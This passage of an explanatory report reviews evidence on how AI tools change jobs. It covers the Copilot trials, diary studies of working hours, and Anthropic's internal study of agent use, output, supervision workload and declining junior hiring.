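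Offsetting effects would be hard to see in these studies of employees, because they rank occupations by how much AI can do or is doing, not by whether it takes over the expert or the routine tasks. If half the exposed workers gained 4% and the other half lost 4%, average pay would not change. The results on schooling and experience show such gains and losses in pay within exposed occupations, though smaller ones.

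Data on base pay can't establish that AI has left pay unchanged, because they omit bonuses and shares, which are largest in well-paid jobs. Danish records, which cover earnings and not just base salary, also show no average effect larger than 2%, but they end in December 2024. A better test would use total pay, follow the same people over time, and separate occupations where AI takes the routine work from those where it takes the expert work.

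## How the mix of tasks within jobs changes

To find out whether AI takes over the routine or the expert part of a job, researchers need to know how workers spend their time. They have less data on this than on hiring or pay. Payroll files and the CPS record a worker's occupation but not their tasks, so neither shows the change when an accountant stops preparing reconciliations and starts checking ones an AI system prepares. O\*NET lists tasks, but it describes a typical worker, and its staff update occupations in turn, so an entry can be several years old.

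AI companies' usage records show which tasks people bring to a chatbot, but not what they do with the time they save. If a report that took an analyst ten hours now takes six, the analyst may write more reports, check the figures more carefully, catch up on email or go home. The usage record looks the same in every case. A few studies measure working time more directly, through software logs or diaries.

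### Office workers with Microsoft's Copilot

The best evidence on office work comes from a randomised trial. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms picked half of them at random to get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarises email threads, drafts text and answers questions about video meetings. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, used software logs to compare the two groups over six months.

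Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. The estimated saving for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, was 3.6 hours, or 31%. The researchers calculated this by dividing the effect of access by the increase in regular use that access caused, which works out to about 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6). This avoids comparing regular users directly with other workers, who may have different jobs or habits. The method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

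According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the paper's 2026 update estimates that the 80% of workers with access who used Copilot saved about two hours a week, or 17%. The estimated effect of access itself hardly changed, at 1.4 hours.

The measured saving also depends on how researchers define time spent on email. In the trial's logs, an email session continues until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another message. Someone who opens one email every ten minutes all morning is therefore counted as spending the whole morning on email. If the same person reads all the messages in one go, the measured time drops sharply, although the reading takes just as long. Copilot users grouped their email into blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time, so part of the saving may come from this change. *Early Impacts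 of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper that also covers documents and meetings, reports that workers with a licence saved only 12 minutes a week on reading email. They read nine fewer emails a week but replied to about as many conversations as before.

Copilot users may also have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, though the evidence is weaker. Time in meetings did not change, and neither the number of documents nor the time spent in Word rose significantly. The logs cover only Microsoft's applications, so they can't show where the saved time went. The 2026 version reports less work outside regular hours, which suggests that some of it became free time.

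Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed the habits they could change alone. Cutting meetings would have required their colleagues' agreement, and only 12% of the median worker's teammates had Copilot. Copilot use also varied by employer, from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's employer predicted use better than the worker's earlier habits did. This fits the interviews in *Working with AI*, in which Anthropic's customers said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles.

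### Open-source programmers

An earlier study of programmers, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), found a larger shift between tasks. It examined GitHub Copilot, a separate product that completes code as a programmer types. GitHub, the site where many programmers share their code, gave it free to developers on highly ranked open-source projects. Because the ranking decided who got free access, the study is less affected by enthusiasts choosing AI tools for themselves. It tracked 187,000 developers from July 2022 to July 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's 2025 publication of the same title.

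Developers with access to AI tools wrote more code and did 24.9% less project management, MIT Sloan reports. They worked more on their own, worked less with others, and tried more new things. The changes were larger for less able developers. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann says the effects were strongest in the first year.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because programmers have since moved from tools that finish a line of code to agents that carry out a whole request. Open-source developers are also often volunteers, who can put off the work they like least, whereas employees still have to do what their managers expect, such as writing weekly progress reports. The logs count activities, not hours, so they don't show how much time developers moved from one task to the other.

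### Longer working days

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which people recorded how they spent their time. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. According to Emory Business (2025), someone who moves to a highly exposed job works 3.5 hours more a week, or about 9% of a 40-hour week. People gave up time with others rather than screen time, according to a brief on the study by Jiang and colleagues.

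Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for longer working hours. An hour of work produces more with AI, so employers and workers both have a reason to add hours. Monitoring software lets employers see and reward effort more precisely. Workers may also have become willing to accept worse terms. They argue that employers keep most of the gain from AI in competitive labour markets.

The Danish records and the Copilot trial don't support the idea that chatbots lengthen the working day. The Danish study rules out an average change in hours of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week, and the Copilot trial found less work outside regular hours. Both studies compare people who use or have the tool with people who don't. Jiang and colleagues compare occupations by exposure, so their result may include the effects of other changes in office jobs, such as remote work. Both findings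 could still be right, because the diaries Jiang and colleagues use also cover AI from before ChatGPT, including monitoring software, and may include evening work that doesn't appear in employers' records.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Agents could change jobs more than these earlier tools did. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This doesn't mean 20 hours of human work, because an agent can run while its user does something else. The session data also doesn't cover what users stopped doing.

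The most detailed source on how the mix of tasks within jobs changes is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (October 2026), in which Wilmers and colleagues studied their own employer. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, they combined staff records, logs of AI use, counts of output, calendars, a staff survey and 17 interviews.

By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and 19 hours in the research teams. Wilmers and colleagues assume a 40-hour week for people, so a ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week. Since a week has 168 hours, the average employee must often have had more than one agent running at once. When an agent splits a job among ten helpers for an hour, the measure counts ten hours. It excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, but shorter ones may still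 count as work. The ratio is therefore better evidence of how fast the use of agents grew than of how much human labour they replaced.

Output per person rose as well. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (batches of changes to the shared code) as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. But Anthropic tripled in size within a year and its revenue surged, so its sales staff might have closed more deals even without AI agents.

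To isolate the effect of AI, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison adjusts for each engineer's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. But they chose when to start, and an engineer who has just begun a large project has reason both to write more code and to try an agent. The researchers acknowledge that "tool adoption is not random" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

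The researchers also checked whether the additional code was worse. They compared agent-written and human-written code from the same engineer, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that engineers deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. This is reassuring, but the engineers may have given the agents easier work, and the deletion measure covers only the first 90 days.

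#### Attention and the management of agents

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can produce. They also calculated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

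| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

At the assumed speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through 9% of them. Much of this text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so the calculation shows that people can't check everything, but it doesn't show how much they do check.

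Employees respond partly by building tools to supervise the agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and setting up dashboards to monitor them. It rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, mistakenly describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. The figure is a share of sessions, based on an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The share of time could be much higher or lower.

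The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Part of the increase is probably due to growth, since a company three times the size has more people to consult. Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the increase was 16%.

#### Whom Anthropic hires

At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Their share changed little in other departments. Because the company grew fast, it still employs more juniors than before, but far fewer than if it had kept hiring in the old proportions. If the company tripled while technical staff went from 61% to 56% of it, the number of junior technical staff rose by roughly 80% (3 × 0.56/0.61 × 14/21 ≈ 1.84).

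The timing somewhat supports the view that AI was responsible. Teams that used Claude most began to question their need for juniors in January 2026, and by April the engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in jobs with more complex Claude use, according to a chart in 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study.

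Most managers said in the same survey that AI had changed the skills they were hiring for. Wilmers and colleagues checked this by using a classifier to identify the qualities mentioned in thousands of interviewers' score cards written since 2024. They found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and the ability to carry out tasks.

### Whether other companies will follow

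Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator because it has already reorganised its work around AI. This is plausible for work that other companies do in the same way. A bank, for example, also employs programmers and lawyers, and people there will also have to answer questions from its AI agents.

The hiring results are harder to generalise. A company that triples in a year needs people who can work without much training, and would probably favour experienced applicants even without AI. In its fifth year, Anthropic earned two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google and Meta did at the same age, so it can also afford experienced people. Its staff know Claude unusually well and presumably worry less about what it costs to run. A company with steady sales might have no buyers for a fivefold increase in code.

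Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and published the results ahead of an expected stock-market listing. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic released only totals.

National data don't yet show the changes seen at Anthropic. In July 2026 Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, who also worked on the staff study, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", Fortune (2026) reported. This doesn't refute the idea that Anthropic is a leading indicator, because changes would appear there before they appeared in the wider economy, but nobody can test that idea until other companies reach a similar level of AI use.

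### Checking, coordinating and new work

Anthropic's records provide most of the evidence that people are moving from producing work to checking it. When its survey asked staff how AI had changed their daily work, 20% of the answers described a change from doing the work to managing Claude. The Copilot trial can't confirm this change because its measure of time in Word doesn't distinguish writing a draft from correcting one that Copilot wrote. Anthropic has measured how long agents wait and how long their output would take to read, but not how long employees spend checking it. Researchers could measure checking in ordinary offices with logs that record whether a person or an AI wrote each passage a worker edits.

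Time spent on coordination fell in some studies of AI tools and rose in others. Open-source developers with GitHub Copilot did less project management, office workers in the Microsoft trial spent less time on email but just as much in meetings, and Anthropic's employees now spend more time in meetings. The type of tool may explain the difference. A tool that completes lines of code makes coding faster and more attractive, while an agent does the coding and leaves people to decide what it should do. But the studies also cover very different workplaces, and none has followed the same people as they switched from one kind of tool to the other.

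The clearest change at Anthropic is that people do work they would previously have left undone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Counting all the work done with Claude therefore overstates the labour saved. If 27 of 100 tasks are new, only 73 replaced work people would have done without Claude.

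Other new tasks come from supervising AI. One Anthropic team used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 it began using AI for them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Danish workers also reported new tasks, but surveys like these rarely record how many hours such tasks take or what they replaced.

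### From junior tasks to junior hires

Junior staff often do well-defined work that a colleague can check quickly, such as fixing a small bug. Hochstein, a software engineer, argues that employers now expect AI agents to do this work, but don't yet trust them to make the judgements a senior engineer makes. Several steps lie between that expectation and a fall in youth employment, and researchers have measured some better than others.

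| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI does tasks that juniors used to do | Usage records show the tasks, but not who did them before. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, such tasks became rarer in adopters' ads for junior jobs, a marginally significant result. |
| Employers don't give juniors other work | Interviews and managers' accounts only |
| Managers hire fewer juniors | Anthropic's staff records and manager survey; lower junior hiring at US adopters |
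| Employment of young people falls behind | ADP records, mainly in occupations where people hand AI whole tasks |

The second step is the least certain. Suppose a team has three juniors who each spend 60% of the week on well-defined tasks. If agents take over those tasks, there is enough work left for 1.2 juniors, so the team needs one or two instead of three. But the employer could also give them other work, as Anthropic did with its website writers. Anthropic's managers increasingly prefer judgement, which suggests that this happens less often for new hires because supervising agents takes experience that graduates don't have.

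Senior colleagues' attention may matter too, because juniors and agents both need it. If an hour of a senior engineer's attention produces more when it goes to agents, training a junior means giving up more output, even if the junior's salary stays the same. Nobody has measured how seniors divide their attention between the two, but Anthropic might be able to do so with the calendars and session logs it already collects.

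Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that AI could also make juniors more attractive to employers. GitHub Copilot changed the work of less able developers most, and if it helped them catch up, a junior using it would be a cheaper substitute for a senior. But Copilot was a tool for people who still wrote the code themselves. With agents, people increasingly contribute judgement, which juniors have had the least time to develop. A randomised trial of coding agents with both junior and senior staff would show which effect is larger, but the largest trial of office workers tested only an assistant for email, documents and meetings.

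Hochstein points out that if companies stop hiring juniors, the industry will eventually run short of seniors. Staff in Anthropic's 2025 study also said that juniors now ask senior colleagues fewer questions, so those who are hired may learn more slowly. Anthropic has given employees shares, set up a system to spot jobs at risk and moved people into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues admit that none of these steps directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. A shortage of seniors would take years to appear in employment data, because graduates who weren't hired in 2026 would only now be starting to learn the job.
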